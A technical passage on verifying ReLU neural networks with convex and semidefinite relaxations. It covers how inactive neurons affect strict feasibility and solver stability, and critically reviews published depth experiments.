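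One way past the barrier is to relax a neuron together with its inputs. The triangle describes y in terms of the single number z and ignores which inputs produced z. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, worked out the tightest convex relaxation of y = max(0, w·x + b) when each input has its own range. For neuron 1 of the four-ReLU example, with z = x₁ + x₂, it gives

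y₁ ≤ 1 + x₁ and y₁ ≤ 1 + x₂.

The upper side of the triangle, y₁ ≤ 1 + (x₁ + x₂)/2, is the average of the two inequalities. At (1, −1) the triangle allows y₁ = 1, but the second inequality allows only the true value of 0. For a neuron with n inputs, the difference between the two relaxations can grow in proportion to n.

The full relaxation can need exponentially many inequalities, but an algorithm can find the most violated one in time proportional to n and add inequalities only as needed. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verifiers on this, a linear-programming one called OptC2V and a faster propagation method called FastC2V. On their test networks, even FastC2V proved more images robust than the best possible triangle method. (*Beta-CROWN* groups OptC2V with the verifiers that relax several neurons jointly, but it relaxes one neuron at a time, jointly with that neuron's inputs.)

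This relaxation still misses the four-ReLU neuron. At (0, 0) it allows each of the four outputs to be 1, as the triangles do, so z can still reach 1. For neuron 1, this value is the average of its outputs at the corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which are 2 and 0. For neuron 2, it is the average of the outputs at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each average is valid for its own neuron, so even the tightest relaxation that treats the neurons separately allows all four outputs to be 1. But no single mixture of inputs gives all four neurons an average output of 1.

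A joint relaxation can prove the property without any splitting. The constraints on pairs of outputs given earlier imply z ≤ −1, so the margin is 0.5. But the verifier has to use them when it computes the limits on z. If it adds them only to the final linear program and keeps the old triangle from −3 to 1, the bound on the margin is 0 and the proof fails.

Joint constraints also need more computation. Salman and colleagues point to semidefinite relaxations as another way past the barrier, because these account for interactions between neurons in the same layer. However, they are not always tighter than triangle relaxations, which can give the better bound when, for example, a layer has only one neuron.

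## Why can one inactive neuron make a semidefinite relaxation hard to solve?

A semidefinite relaxation tracks products of neuron values as well as the values themselves, so it can rule out combinations that a separate triangle for each neuron would allow. Once a verifier has proved a neuron inactive, deleting it barely changes the bound from a linear relaxation, but leaving it in a semidefinite relaxation can make the problem much harder to solve numerically.

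### From products to a matrix

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang proposed this relaxation for network verification in 2018. It starts from an exact description of the ReLU. The equation y = max(0, z) holds exactly when

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y(y − z) = 0.

The third condition makes y equal to 0 or z, and the first two pick the larger. A range l ≤ y ≤ u also becomes quadratic, because (y − l)(y − u) ≤ 0 rearranges to

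y² ≤ (l + u)y − lu.

The input box gives each input a condition of the same form. Here l and u are the lower and upper bounds on the neuron's output y, as in Ueda and colleagues, so a neuron proved inactive has u = 0.

The next step is to give every product its own variable. For one input x and one neuron y, write X for x², C for xy and Y for y², and put them in a matrix:

P = [1 x y; x X C; y C Y].

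All the conditions are now linear in the entries of P. If X, C and Y are the true products, every row of P is a multiple of the first, so P has rank one. This rank condition is the only difficult one, so the relaxation replaces it with the weaker requirement that P have no negative eigenvalue. For a digit classifier with 784 pixels and two hidden layers of 100 neurons, P has 985 rows.

Every matrix P with a 1 in the corner and no negative eigenvalue is a table of averages for some random numbers x and y. For example, X is the average of x² and C is the average of xy. The relaxation therefore requires y(y − z) = 0 only on average, and y can sometimes be negative.

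This gives a simple limit on y. If y² and yz have the same average, then (2y − z)² has the same average as z². The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so

average y ≤ ½(average z + √(average z²)).

The right side equals max(0, z) when z is constant, but it is positive whenever z varies, even if z is always negative.

The limit is still tight enough to prove the four-ReLU neuron inactive, which no single-neuron relaxation can do. The four ReLUs have pre-activations x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ and their negatives, so the averages of z cancel in the sum. Let r² be the average of (x₁ + x₂)² and s² the average of (x₁ − x₂)². The four outputs then add up to at most r + s. Since r² + s² is twice the average of x₁² + x₂², it is at most 4, and r + s is at most 2√2 ≈ 2.83. The triangle relaxation allowed a sum of 4, and the true maximum is 2. The second-layer neuron subtracts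 3 from the sum, so its pre-activation is at most −0.17 in the semidefinite relaxation.

### A zero on the diagonal

Suppose the verifier has proved a neuron inactive and encodes this in the relaxation as u = 0, with some l ≤ 0. The layer bound becomes Y ≤ l·y. Since l ≤ 0 and y ≥ 0, this gives Y ≤ 0. But Y is a diagonal entry of a positive semidefinite matrix, so it cannot be negative, and therefore Y = 0.

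The rest of the neuron's row must then be zero as well. Take any other diagonal entry p and the entry q that links it to the neuron. The 2 × 2 block [p q; q 0] has determinant −q², which cannot be negative, so q = 0. In particular y = 0, which is correct. But a matrix with a row of zeros has an eigenvalue of zero, so no allowed P has only positive eigenvalues. (The inequality printed in Ueda and colleagues' proof adds lu where it should subtract it, which makes no difference when u = 0.)

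The relaxation is strictly feasible if it allows at least one positive definite P, meaning a P whose eigenvalues are all positive. These matrices form the interior of the set of matrices with no negative eigenvalue, and the matrices in the set that have a zero eigenvalue form its boundary. Ueda and colleagues test for strict feasibility by maximizing the smallest eigenvalue of P over all allowed P. The relaxation is strictly feasible exactly when this maximum is positive. A single neuron with u = 0 makes the maximum zero, so the relaxation is not strictly feasible, however large the rest of the network is.

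Ueda and colleagues conclude that any neuron that is always inactive has this effect. But their proof uses the constraint u = 0, so it does not apply to a missed inactive neuron, whose u is positive.

### One neuron, four treatments

Take a neuron with z = x − 2, where x ranges from −1 to 1. Its pre-activation runs from −3 to −1, so it is inactive. The relaxation requires

X ≤ 1, y ≥ 0, y ≥ x − 2, Y = C − 2y.

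Let the margin be 0.1 − y. The true margin is 0.1 everywhere.

If the verifier adds the bound u = 0, then y = 0 by the argument above. The bound on the margin is exact, but the feasible set no longer has an interior.

If the verifier leaves this bound out, the interior comes back. For example, x = 0, X = 0.9, y = 0.05, C = 0.2 and Y = 0.1 satisfy every condition, and the smallest eigenvalue of P is about 0.05. But now y can be positive. Expanding (x − 2y)², whose average cannot be negative, gives

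0 ≤ X − 4C + 4Y = X − 8y ≤ 1 − 8y,

so y is at most 1/8. The relaxation reaches this value when x is 1 with probability 5/8 and −1 with probability 3/8, and y is always x/2. The average of x is then 1/4, the average of x² is 1 and the average of y is 1/8. Neither case is possible for the real neuron. The product y(y − z) is 3/4 in the first case and −5/4 in the second, but it averages to zero. The bound on the margin is −0.025, so the proof fails.

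Deleting the neuron leaves P = [1 x; x X] and a margin of 0.1. The bound is exact, and x = 0 with X = 0.5 is an interior point.

The verifier can also keep the neuron and add a product constraint. In the real network, y and 1 − x are both non-negative, so y(1 − x) ≥ 0. In P, this becomes C ≤ y. The ReLU equation then gives Y = C − 2y ≤ −y ≤ 0, which forces Y = 0 and y = 0. The bound is exact again, but the relaxation loses its interior even though nobody stated that the neuron was inactive.

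| Treatment | Largest y | Bound on the margin | Interior |
|---|---|---|---|
| State u = 0 | 0 | 0.1 | no |
| State no bound on y | 1/8 | −0.025 | yes |
| Delete the neuron | 0 | 0.1 | yes |
| State no bound, add y(1 − x) ≥ 0 | 0 | 0.1 | no |

The triangle relaxation is exact for this neuron, because it sets y = 0 whenever the upper limit on z is at most zero. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts* (Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the same weakness of the semidefinite relaxation with an inactive neuron whose pre-activation is the input itself, between −4 and 0. Without a bound on the output, the limit on the average of y lets this neuron reach 1/2 instead of 0. This looseness can matter in practice. On a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, the original semidefinite relaxation proved fewer images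 robust than the triangle relaxation at radii of 0.03, 0.035 and 0.04, and took longer.

A missed inactive neuron falls between the first two treatments. Suppose the verifier uses the bounds l = 0 and a small positive u for the neuron z = x − 2. The layer bound is then Y ≤ uy. Expanding (x − cy)² with c = 1 + 2/u shows that y is at most u/(2 + u)² when u is at most 2. For u = 0.01, y is at most about 0.0025 and Y at most about 0.000025. The smallest eigenvalue of P can't exceed Y, so the feasible set has a very thin interior, though it is nonempty for every positive u.

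### What the solver loses

A semidefinite program has a dual, a second problem of finding multipliers that combine the constraints into a proof of a bound. The dual's optimal value is the best bound that such proofs can approach. Slater's condition requires a problem to be strictly feasible. According to the theorem Ueda and colleagues use, if the original problem and its dual both satisfy this condition, both have optimal solutions and their optimal values are equal.

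Interior-point methods, the usual solvers for these problems, keep P positive definite at every step. In effect, they add a penalty that grows without limit as an eigenvalue of P approaches zero. If no P that meets the constraints is positive definite, every matrix the solver works with violates some constraint. As the solver reduces these violations, at least one eigenvalue shrinks towards zero, and the equations it solves at each step become very sensitive to rounding.

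A problem with one unknown product shows what happens to the multipliers. Maximise y subject to

P = [1 y; y Y] with no negative eigenvalue, and Y ≤ 0.

The determinant gives y² ≤ Y ≤ 0, so the maximum is 0. A dual proof of the bound y ≤ t uses a multiplier μ ≥ 0 on the constraint Y ≤ 0. It needs t − y + μY to be non-negative for every P with a 1 in the corner and no negative eigenvalue, because then y ≤ t + μY ≤ t. This holds exactly when the matrix [t −½; −½ μ] has no negative eigenvalue, which means that

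tμ ≥ 1/4.

A multiplier of μ = 25 proves y ≤ 0.01, but proving y ≤ 0.000001 requires μ = 250,000. No finite multiplier proves y ≤ 0, so the dual bound approaches the correct value of 0, but the dual problem has no optimal solution.

The same calculation shows how rounding errors grow. If the solver accepts Y ≤ δ instead of Y ≤ 0, y can be as large as √δ. A tolerance of 10⁻⁸ on the constraint therefore allows an error of up to 10⁻⁴ in y. Ueda and colleagues found that MOSEK, a commercial solver, returned solutions that slightly violated equality constraints, which was one reason they chose a different solver.

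The full ReLU constraints do not cure the problem. For the neuron z = x − 2, expanding (x − cy)² gives

y ≤ 1/(4c) + (c − 2)Y/4.

With l = u = 0, the layer bound is Y ≤ 0. For any c ≥ 2, giving this bound a multiplier of (c − 2)/4 proves y ≤ 1/(4c). This is 0.01 at c = 25, and it approaches 0 only as the multiplier grows to infinity. No other finite multipliers prove y ≤ 0 either, because relaxing the layer bound to Y ≤ δ lets y rise to (√δ − δ)/2, which exceeds any fixed multiple of δ when δ is small enough.

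Finite multipliers can exist even when the relaxation has no interior, because Slater's condition is sufficient for them but not necessary. With the product constraint C ≤ y, the ReLU equation gives y ≤ −Y ≤ 0, so a finite multiplier proves the exact bound. The same happens if the verifier states u = 0 with a negative lower limit such as l = −3, since Y ≤ −3y implies y ≤ −Y/3 ≤ 0.

### Why the two optimal values still agree

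Ueda and colleagues warn that without strong duality the gap between the two optimal values may not be zero. For some semidefinite programs this is true. Take a symmetric 3 × 3 matrix with entries q₁₁, q₁₂ and so on and no negative eigenvalue, and minimise q₃₃ subject to

q₁₁ = 0, q₃₃ + 2q₁₂ = 1.

The zero on the diagonal forces q₁₂ = 0, so the minimum is 1. But if q₁₁ is changed to any δ > 0, we can set q₁₂ = 1/2, q₂₂ = 1/(4δ) and q₃₃ = 0, and the minimum falls to 0. A dual bound with finite multipliers changes by only a fixed multiple of δ, so it cannot exceed 0, which leaves a duality gap of 1.

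This example depends on q₂₂ growing without limit as δ shrinks. In the verification relaxation, no entry of P can do that. Ueda and colleagues themselves prove that the diagonal entries for each layer have a bounded sum. For the inputs the bound is

T₀ = (‖x̄‖ + ρ√n)²,

where ‖x̄‖ is the Euclidean length of the box's centre and n is the number of inputs. Each later layer has the bound

T_{k+1} = (1 + T_k) · (sum of the squares of the layer's weights and biases).

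For the neuron z = x − 2, this gives T₀ = 1 and T₁ = 2 · (1 + 4) = 10. The true limit on Y is 1, because C is at most √Y and Y = C − 2y ≤ √Y. The formula is loose, but any finite bound is enough. If the allowed matrices form a bounded set and at least one exists, the dual is strictly feasible, which is enough to make the duality gap zero. The network's values at any input in the box provide an allowed matrix.

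A missing interior therefore cannot create a true gap between the relaxed minimum and the best bound the dual can approach. But it can leave the dual without finite optimal multipliers and make the calculation numerically unstable, so a solver may stop without a reliable answer.

A verifier does not always need the optimal multipliers. Any multipliers that satisfy the dual's constraints prove a valid bound, and the proof succeeds as soon as the bound on the margin is positive. In the example with l = u = 0, c = 5 gives

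0 ≤ X − 20y + 15Y ≤ 1 − 20y,

so y ≤ 0.05 and the margin is at least 0.05. The multiplier on Y ≤ 0 is only 0.75. A solver that is still far from closing the gap may thus already have a proof.

Rounding can make the computed multipliers slightly invalid, but a verifier can correct for this. If the matrix that should have no negative eigenvalues has a smallest eigenvalue of −ε, the correction weakens the bound by at most ε times the sum of the diagonal entries of P. In the one-neuron example this sum is at most 3, so an error of 10⁻⁶ weakens the bound by at most 3 × 10⁻⁶. In a deep network the limits T_k can become very large. The verifier can use its layer bounds instead, because the proof only has to hold for the real network, where Y = y² ≤ u².

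### Deletion as one step of facial reduction

Facial reduction is a general repair for a missing interior. The matrices with no negative eigenvalue form a cone, and a face is a part of its boundary that is itself a smaller cone of the same kind. If every allowed matrix lies in one face, the solver can work only inside that face.

*Face Structure in Partial Facial Reduction of Semidefinite Relaxations of Binary Programs* (2026) describes a single step. When a feasible problem has no interior, some combination of its constraints gives a nonzero matrix E, with no negative eigenvalue, such that the sum of the products of matching entries of E and P is zero for every allowed P. The step collects the vectors that E sends to zero, uses a basis of them as the columns of a matrix V, and writes

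P = V R Vᵀ,

where R is a smaller matrix with no negative eigenvalue. The solver then looks for R instead of P.

For a neuron with u = 0, E has a 1 in the diagonal position of Y and zeros everywhere else. The sum of products is Y, which is always 0. The vectors that E sends to zero are those whose entry for this neuron is zero, so V is the identity matrix without the neuron's column, and R is P without the neuron's row and column. Deleting a proven inactive neuron is therefore one step of facial reduction. If several neurons have u = 0, E can have a 1 in the diagonal position for each of them, and one step deletes them all.

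Finding E is usually the hard part of facial reduction. *Partial facial reduction* (Permenter and Parrilo, 2014) describes the standard algorithm, which solves another semidefinite program at each step, and proposes replacing the cone in that search with simpler approximations. For inactive neurons, the verifier can skip the search because its layer bounds already identify the diagonal entries.

Ueda and colleagues mention facial reduction but did not try it. They objected that it requires solving more semidefinite programs, may introduce new instability and does not always restore strict feasibility. However, their own preprocessing already performs a special case of facial reduction without solving any extra semidefinite programs. The objection about strict feasibility applies to partial or numerical versions. In exact arithmetic, each full step lowers the dimension, and another step is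 available until the problem is strictly feasible, so the process must restore strict feasibility to any feasible problem.

Deleting one neuron may leave another that also needs deleting. Suppose the inactive neuron y feeds a neuron q in the next layer with pre-activation 2y − 0.4. Once y is deleted, the ReLU equation for q sets the entry for q² equal to −0.4q. Since neither q nor this entry can be negative, both must be zero, so the feasible set still has no interior, even if the verifier has stated no bound on q. If the verifier recomputes q's range after setting y = 0, it finds that q's pre-activation is always −0.4 and can delete q too.

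Deletion also makes each step of the solver faster. Batten and colleagues proved that removing the inactive neurons from their relaxation does not change its optimal value. They also replaced the single large matrix with a smaller one for each pair of neighbouring layers, which does not change the optimal value either. Together, these changes made their verifier about a hundred times faster than the original relaxation on the classifier with two layers of 64 neurons. Inactive neurons still need to be deleted after the matrix is split, because a neuron with u = 0 puts a row of zeros into every smaller matrix that contains it.

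### Setting the output to zero without deleting the neuron

A verifier can use the fact that a neuron is inactive without fixing Y. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, bound the outputs of a network whose input is random with a known mean and covariance. They work directly with the multipliers and combine the ReLU conditions into one inequality. For a single neuron it is

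λ(y² − zy) + ν(y − z) + ηy ≥ 0.

The multiplier λ can have either sign because y² − zy is always zero. The other two multipliers must be non-negative because they multiply quantities that are only known to be non-negative.

If a neuron is inactive, y ≥ 0 holds with equality, so η can have either sign as well. For an active neuron, y = z and the sign of ν is free. Fazlyab and colleagues also use a condition that links each pair of neurons in a layer,

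(y_j − y_i)² ≤ (y_j − y_i)(z_j − z_i).

It holds with equality if both neurons are inactive or both are active, so its multiplier can then have either sign too. Removing each sign restriction allows more dual proofs and can tighten the bound. They suggest using interval arithmetic to find some of these neurons.

For z = x − 2, the bound is exact only if η may be negative. The dual can then cancel y directly and prove y ≤ 0 with a finite multiplier. If η ≥ 0 is required, the best bound that these single-neuron conditions can prove is y ≤ 1/8.

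Freeing η replaces the constraint y ≥ 0 on P with y = 0. This adds no constraint on Y, so the interior remains. For example, x = 0, X = 0.9, y = 0 and C = Y = 0.2 give a positive definite P. This treatment also gives the exact margin without deleting the neuron.

But the leftover Y can loosen the bound in the next layer. Suppose a second-layer neuron has pre-activation y − 1, so its true output is 0. The relaxation allows x to be 1 or −1 with equal probability and y to equal x, so the average of y is 0 but the average of y² is 1. The average of (y − 1)² is then 2, and the second neuron's output can reach ½(−1 + √2) ≈ 0.21. Deleting the first neuron removes this error because the second neuron's pre-activation becomes the constant −1.

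Batten and colleagues attribute the removal of inactive neurons to the triangle's upper side, which they add to the semidefinite relaxation as a linear constraint. For an inactive neuron this constraint is y ≤ 0, which leaves Y free, so it may not be enough on its own to justify removing a neuron that feeds another hidden layer. Their relaxation also includes layer bounds for those neurons, which force Y to be zero.

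### Switching neurons off during a search

Branch and bound can create the same zero deliberately by splitting on an unstable neuron. In the off case, z ≤ 0 and therefore u = 0. This is desirable in a linear relaxation. Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2024) proved in *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations* that for a network with one hidden layer, splitting the inputs by the sign of every pre-activation makes the triangle relaxation exact.

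Setting an inactive neuron's output u to 0 in a semidefinite relaxation puts a zero on the diagonal of the matrix P, so the feasible set has no interior. Suppose a neuron has input z = x, with x between −1 and 1. It is off when x is between −1 and 0. Deleting the neuron in this case and keeping the condition x ≤ 0 leaves P = [1 x; x X] with X ≤ −x, which has an interior point at x = −0.5 and X = 0.4. The verifier can delete the neuron only in this case of the search, because the neuron turns on when x > 0.

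A neuron that is always on is less of a problem. The equation y = z makes the averages of y and z equal but does not force a diagonal entry of P to zero. With z = x, the ReLU equation gives Y = C, and P is positive definite whenever Y lies strictly between x² and X.

Two methods for semidefinite branch and bound avoid the on/off split. Anderson and colleagues split the range of an input coordinate into equal parts, and their semidefinite relaxation includes no bounds on hidden neurons. Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio (2023), in *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification*, split along directions that combine neurons from two neighbouring layers.

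Their directions come from the ReLU equation. For the neuron z = x − 2, the quadratic part of the equation is y² − xy, with the matrix [0 −½; −½ 1]. Its eigenvalues are about 1.21 and −0.21, and the eigenvector of the negative one is about (0.92, 0.38). Lan and colleagues show that such a matrix has at most one negative eigenvalue for any neuron, and that the relaxation is exact if P agrees with true products along all of these directions. Write t for the combination 0.92x + 0.38y, with limits L ≤ t ≤ U. They add the constraint

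average t² ≤ (L + U) · average t − LU,

then cut the interval from L to U in half and solve both cases. They always choose the direction in which the average of t² differs most from the square of the average, after weighting by the size of the eigenvalue.

These splits thin the interior without creating a row of zeros. The constraint limits the variance of t to (U − L)²/4, and the smallest eigenvalue of P cannot exceed this variance. Halving the interval ten times lowers the limit by a factor of about a million. Splitting an input coordinate has the same effect. A thin interior is easier to repair than a missing one, because the verifier can center t on the middle of its interval and rescale it by the interval's width, while no change of variables can make a matrix with a zero eigenvalue positive definite.

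The extra cases let Lan and colleagues prove 47% of images robust on a digit classifier with eight hidden layers of 100 neurons, compared with 35% for Batten and colleagues' relaxation, but the mean solver time rose from 446 to 625 seconds per image. β-CROWN, which splits neurons and uses bound propagation, proved 69% in 461 seconds using a graphics processor.

Removing inactive neurons also shortens each solver step. Lan and colleagues put the time for one step at order n³m + n²m² + m³, where n is the number of matrix rows and m the number of equations, and removal reduces both. Their algorithm computes the layer bounds only once, before the first split, so a neuron that becomes inactive in one part of the search keeps its old positive upper limit there. Such a neuron does not force a diagonal entry to zero, so it does not remove the interior that way, but it stays in the matrix and can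 still loosen the bound.

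## Do inactive neurons explain why semidefinite verifiers fail on deep networks?

The usual explanation for why semidefinite verifiers fail on deep networks is that they require too much computation. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, write that the verifiers' cubic complexity restricts them to small models. Ueda and colleagues propose a more fundamental reason: as a network gets deeper, its relaxation loses strict feasibility, partly because of inactive neurons. Their measurements show a steep decline with depth, but they do not show that the relaxation loses strict feasibility, and inactive neurons probably account for little of the decline.

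### The test and the depth experiments

The test for strict feasibility finds how large the smallest eigenvalue of P can be. It sets P = X + λI, where I is the identity matrix and X has no negative eigenvalue, and maximises λ subject to the relaxation's constraints on P. Adding λI raises every eigenvalue by λ, so if the maximum is positive, some allowed P is positive definite. In the standard form that Ueda and colleagues use, each inequality becomes an equation with an added slack variable. These variables are also on the diagonal, so λ can't exceed the slack in the tightest inequality.

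The true maximum is never negative, because the network's values at any input in the box give an allowed P with no negative eigenvalue, so λ = 0 is always possible. Any negative result therefore comes from solver error.

Ueda and colleagues trained fully connected networks with 2 to 16 layers of 20 neurons on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. They shrank the images to 5 × 5 pixels because they solved the test in 512-bit arithmetic, which is slow. For each dataset and depth, they tested ten images on each of five networks, for a total of 50 instances. "Solved" in the table means the solver finished with a guarantee of optimality.

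| Layers | MNIST, solved | MNIST, average λ | Fashion-MNIST, solved | Fashion-MNIST, average λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 2.13 × 10⁻⁵ | 100% | 5.79 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 4 | 98% | 1.72 × 10⁻⁶ | 100% | 4.93 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 6 | 98% | 8.06 × 10⁻⁸ | 98% | 1.56 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 8 | 98% | 3.52 × 10⁻⁹ | 94% | 4.98 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10 | 18% | −4.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 26% | −2.57 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 12 | 2% | −8.31 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4% | −6.90 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
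| 16 | 0% | −1.20 × 10⁻⁹ | 0% | −9.35 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

They conclude that the relaxation almost always lacks an interior at ten or more layers. The decline up to eight layers is clear and nearly the same on both datasets. The last three rows are harder to interpret because the averages are supposed to cover only solved instances, but the table gives one for 16 layers, where the solver solved none. At 12 layers on MNIST, it solved only one instance, yet the paper reports a spread around the average. These figures must include unfinished runs.

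The paper also leaves out the radius of the input box, which directly limits λ. An input that can move by at most ρ has variance at most ρ² in any allowed P, and the smallest eigenvalue can't exceed that variance. A radius of 0.01 would cap λ at 10⁻⁴ at any network depth.

Ueda and colleagues then tested four published digit classifiers with 100 neurons per layer, using one instance of each and an ordinary-precision solver. Two of the three two-layer networks gave positive values, 1.14 × 10⁻⁴ and 5.29 × 10⁻⁵. The third gave −1.26 × 10⁻⁵, and a nine-layer network gave −1.80 × 10⁻⁴. Ueda and colleagues count all four as losses of strict feasibility, "at or near zero". But the negative value for the nine-layer network means the solver was off by at least 1.80 × 10⁻⁴ there, which is larger in magnitude than any of the other three values. One of the two positive values is also larger than both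 averages for the small two-layer networks, which they treat as having an interior, and the other lies between those averages. With errors of this size, the check can't confirm the loss of an interior in any of the four.

### The argument from inactive neurons

In theory, a single neuron with a stated upper bound of u = 0 removes the interior by putting a zero on the diagonal of P. Deeper networks have more neurons that could be inactive. Their layer bounds also tend to be looser, so fast methods such as α-CROWN miss more of the inactive neurons. Because no practical method finds them all and one is enough to remove the interior, Ueda and colleagues conclude that the problem has no trivial fix.

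An inactive neuron does not always have u = 0, and the zero-diagonal proof covers only neurons that do. Ueda and colleagues deleted all of those neurons before they ran the test, so the proof describes matrices that they never gave to the solver. The inactive neurons that remained had positive limits, and the proof does not apply to them.

### What a missed inactive neuron does to the interior

Take a missed inactive neuron whose output has the stated limits 0 and u, with u > 0. Write y for its entry in the first row of P and Y for its diagonal entry. The layer bound gives Y ≤ uy. Since P has no negative eigenvalue, y² ≤ Y. Together these give y ≤ u, and therefore

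Y ≤ u².

The smallest eigenvalue of P is at most Y, so it is at most u² too. A slightly better estimate uses the variance Y − y², which the smallest eigenvalue can't exceed either:

Y − y² ≤ uy − y² ≤ u²/4.

A missed neuron with u = 0.01 therefore limits the smallest eigenvalue to at most 0.000025. This makes the interior thin, but it can still be nonempty. For the earlier neuron z = x − 2, the entries x = 0, x² = 0.9, y = 0.001, xy = 0.002009 and y² = 0.000009 satisfy every equality constraint and strictly satisfy every inequality, and the smallest eigenvalue of P is about 0.0000035.

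This reverses the pattern in linear relaxations, where a missed neuron loosens the bounds more the larger its u. In the semidefinite relaxation, the interior becomes very thin only when u is close to zero. To account for the average of 3.52 × 10⁻⁹ at eight layers, a missed neuron would need a u of roughly 0.0001. That is possible, but only if α-CROWN fell about 0.0001 short of proving the neuron inactive.

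The estimate also has little to do with inactivity, because the same argument caps the smallest eigenvalue at (u − l)²/4 for any neuron with stated limits l and u. An active neuron whose output ranges from 5 to 5.001 thins the interior as much as a missed inactive neuron with u = 0.001. If l = u, the neuron's output is constant and the interior disappears, whatever the output's value.

### An interior exists at any depth

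In this relaxation, missed inactive neurons do not usually remove the interior at all. The relaxation without limits on hidden neurons shows why. Assume that the radius is positive and that each remaining neuron has at least one nonzero weight from an input or from another remaining neuron. Every allowed P is a table of averages for some random values, so it is enough to construct suitable random values:

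1. Let the inputs vary independently around the centre of the box, each with a variance below ρ².
2. For a neuron in the next layer, let z be its pre-activation, with average m and variance V. V is positive because no combination of the values so far is constant.
3. Set y = c + (z − m)/2 + noise. Choose c slightly larger than both 0 and m, and let the noise be independent of everything else, with average 0 and variance V/4 − c(c − m).
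4. Do the same for every other neuron in the layer, then move on to the next layer.

With this choice, y² and yz both have the average cm + V/2, so the ReLU equation y(y − z) = 0 holds on average, as the relaxation requires. The average of y is c, which is greater than both 0 and m. As c approaches the larger of 0 and m, the product c(c − m) approaches 0, so the variance of the noise can always be positive. Each neuron has its own noise, so no combination of values is constant and P is positive definite. The argument holds for any number of layers and any set of inactive neurons.

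Adding the limits 0 and u for a neuron that is off requires only a small change. For negative m, we replace the ½ in step 3 with a fraction β below u/(u + |m|). Then y² has the average cm + βV, and the layer bound becomes c(u + |m|) ≥ βV. If V is small, a value of c slightly above βV/(u + |m|) satisfies this bound and still leaves some variance for the noise. We can make V as small as necessary by varying the inputs less. For a neuron that is on, small variances also leave slack in the layer bound, as long as the neuron's output at the chosen input lies strictly between its limits.

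The relaxation therefore still has an interior if, for some input strictly inside the box, every active neuron's output is strictly between its limits and every neuron that is off for that input has u > 0. Computed limits in deep layers are usually loose enough for such an input to exist. The interior is lost in special cases, such as when a neuron has l = u or when an inactive neuron receives input only from deleted neurons. Extra constraints can also remove the interior by forcing an inactive neuron's output to zero, as the product constraint y(1 − x) ≥ 0 did for the neuron z = x − 2. The relaxation that Ueda and colleagues tested has no such product constraints.

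### The eigenvalue theorem

Their second theoretical argument is about small weights. It uses the limits T_k, given earlier, on the sum of each layer's diagonal entries. The theorem states that the smallest eigenvalue of P is at most

(1 + T_k) · (sum of the squares of one neuron's incoming weights and bias)

for every neuron, where T_k belongs to the layer below it. Ueda and colleagues conclude that a single neuron with very small weights can bring the smallest eigenvalue close to zero.

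This is true, but the theorem gives only an upper limit, which does not fall steadily with depth. Suppose T₀ = 1 and each layer has 20 neurons, each with weights whose squares sum to 1, so that T_{k+1} = 20(1 + T_k). The first four layers then give limits of 2, 41, 821 and 16,421. The theorem's limit is the smallest of these, so it is 2 for this network at any depth. The measured values, by contrast, fall by a factor of about 18 with every two layers.

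Since 1 + T_k is at least 1, the limit also can't drop below the smallest sum of squares in the network. The limit could explain the eight-layer average only if some neuron's incoming weights and bias formed a vector no longer than about 0.00006. Going from 40 neurons to 160 gives a network more chances to contain a short vector, but is unlikely to shorten the shortest one enough to lower the limit 6,000-fold. Ueda and colleagues also tried rescaling the weights to lengthen the short vectors, which did little to help the solver.

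### Removing one constraint at a time

Ueda and colleagues repeated the test on two weaker relaxations to find out which constraints matter. The first drops the ReLU equation but keeps the layer bounds, and the second keeps the ReLU equation but drops all limits on hidden neurons. The table gives the average λ.

| Layers | Without the ReLU equation | Without hidden-layer bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.93 × 10⁻⁵ |
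| 4 | 5.53 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.86 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 6 | 1.55 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.92 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 8 | 3.75 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.56 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10 | 9.93 × 10⁻¹¹ | 8.55 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 12 | 8.88 × 10⁻¹³ | −4.05 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 16 | 6.38 × 10⁻¹⁶ | −1.07 × 10⁻⁹ |

The paper doesn't name the dataset for these runs, but it is probably MNIST. Dropping a constraint can't lower the true λ, yet the eight-layer average without the ReLU equation is below the Fashion-MNIST average for the full relaxation.

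On that assumption, dropping the hidden-layer bounds raises λ by a factor of 2.3 at two layers and 4.4 at eight, so the bounds thin the interior, and more so in deeper networks. But even without them, λ falls by a factor of about 3,200 from two to eight layers, compared with about 6,100 in the full relaxation. The cap of u²/4 can't cause this decline, because no neuron has a stated u once the hidden-layer bounds are dropped. An inactive neuron can then have noise with a variance close to V/4, like any other neuron. Most of the decline up to eight layers must therefore have another cause.

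The zero-diagonal argument uses only the layer bounds, so it also applies to the column without the ReLU equation. If a neuron with u = 0 had stayed in the network, λ would be exactly zero in this column too. The averages are positive down to 16 layers, so the preprocessing seems to have removed these neurons as intended, at least in most instances.

A plausible cause of the decline is that changes in the input have less effect in deeper layers, which narrows every neuron's range. A common default initialisation draws each of a neuron's n weights uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n. In an untrained network, these weights reduce the variance of a small disturbance to about a third in each layer, and the ReLUs halve what remains, so the variance falls by a factor of about 6 per layer, or 36 every two layers. Without the ReLU equation, λ fell by factors of 36, 41 and 38 in the three steps from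 four to ten layers. The match may be a coincidence, since λ fell by a factor of 13 from two to four layers and 112 from ten to twelve. The paper reports neither the initialisation nor the accuracy of the trained networks, so it is unclear whether they started with these weights or whether the deepest ones learned anything.

### Vanished or very thin?

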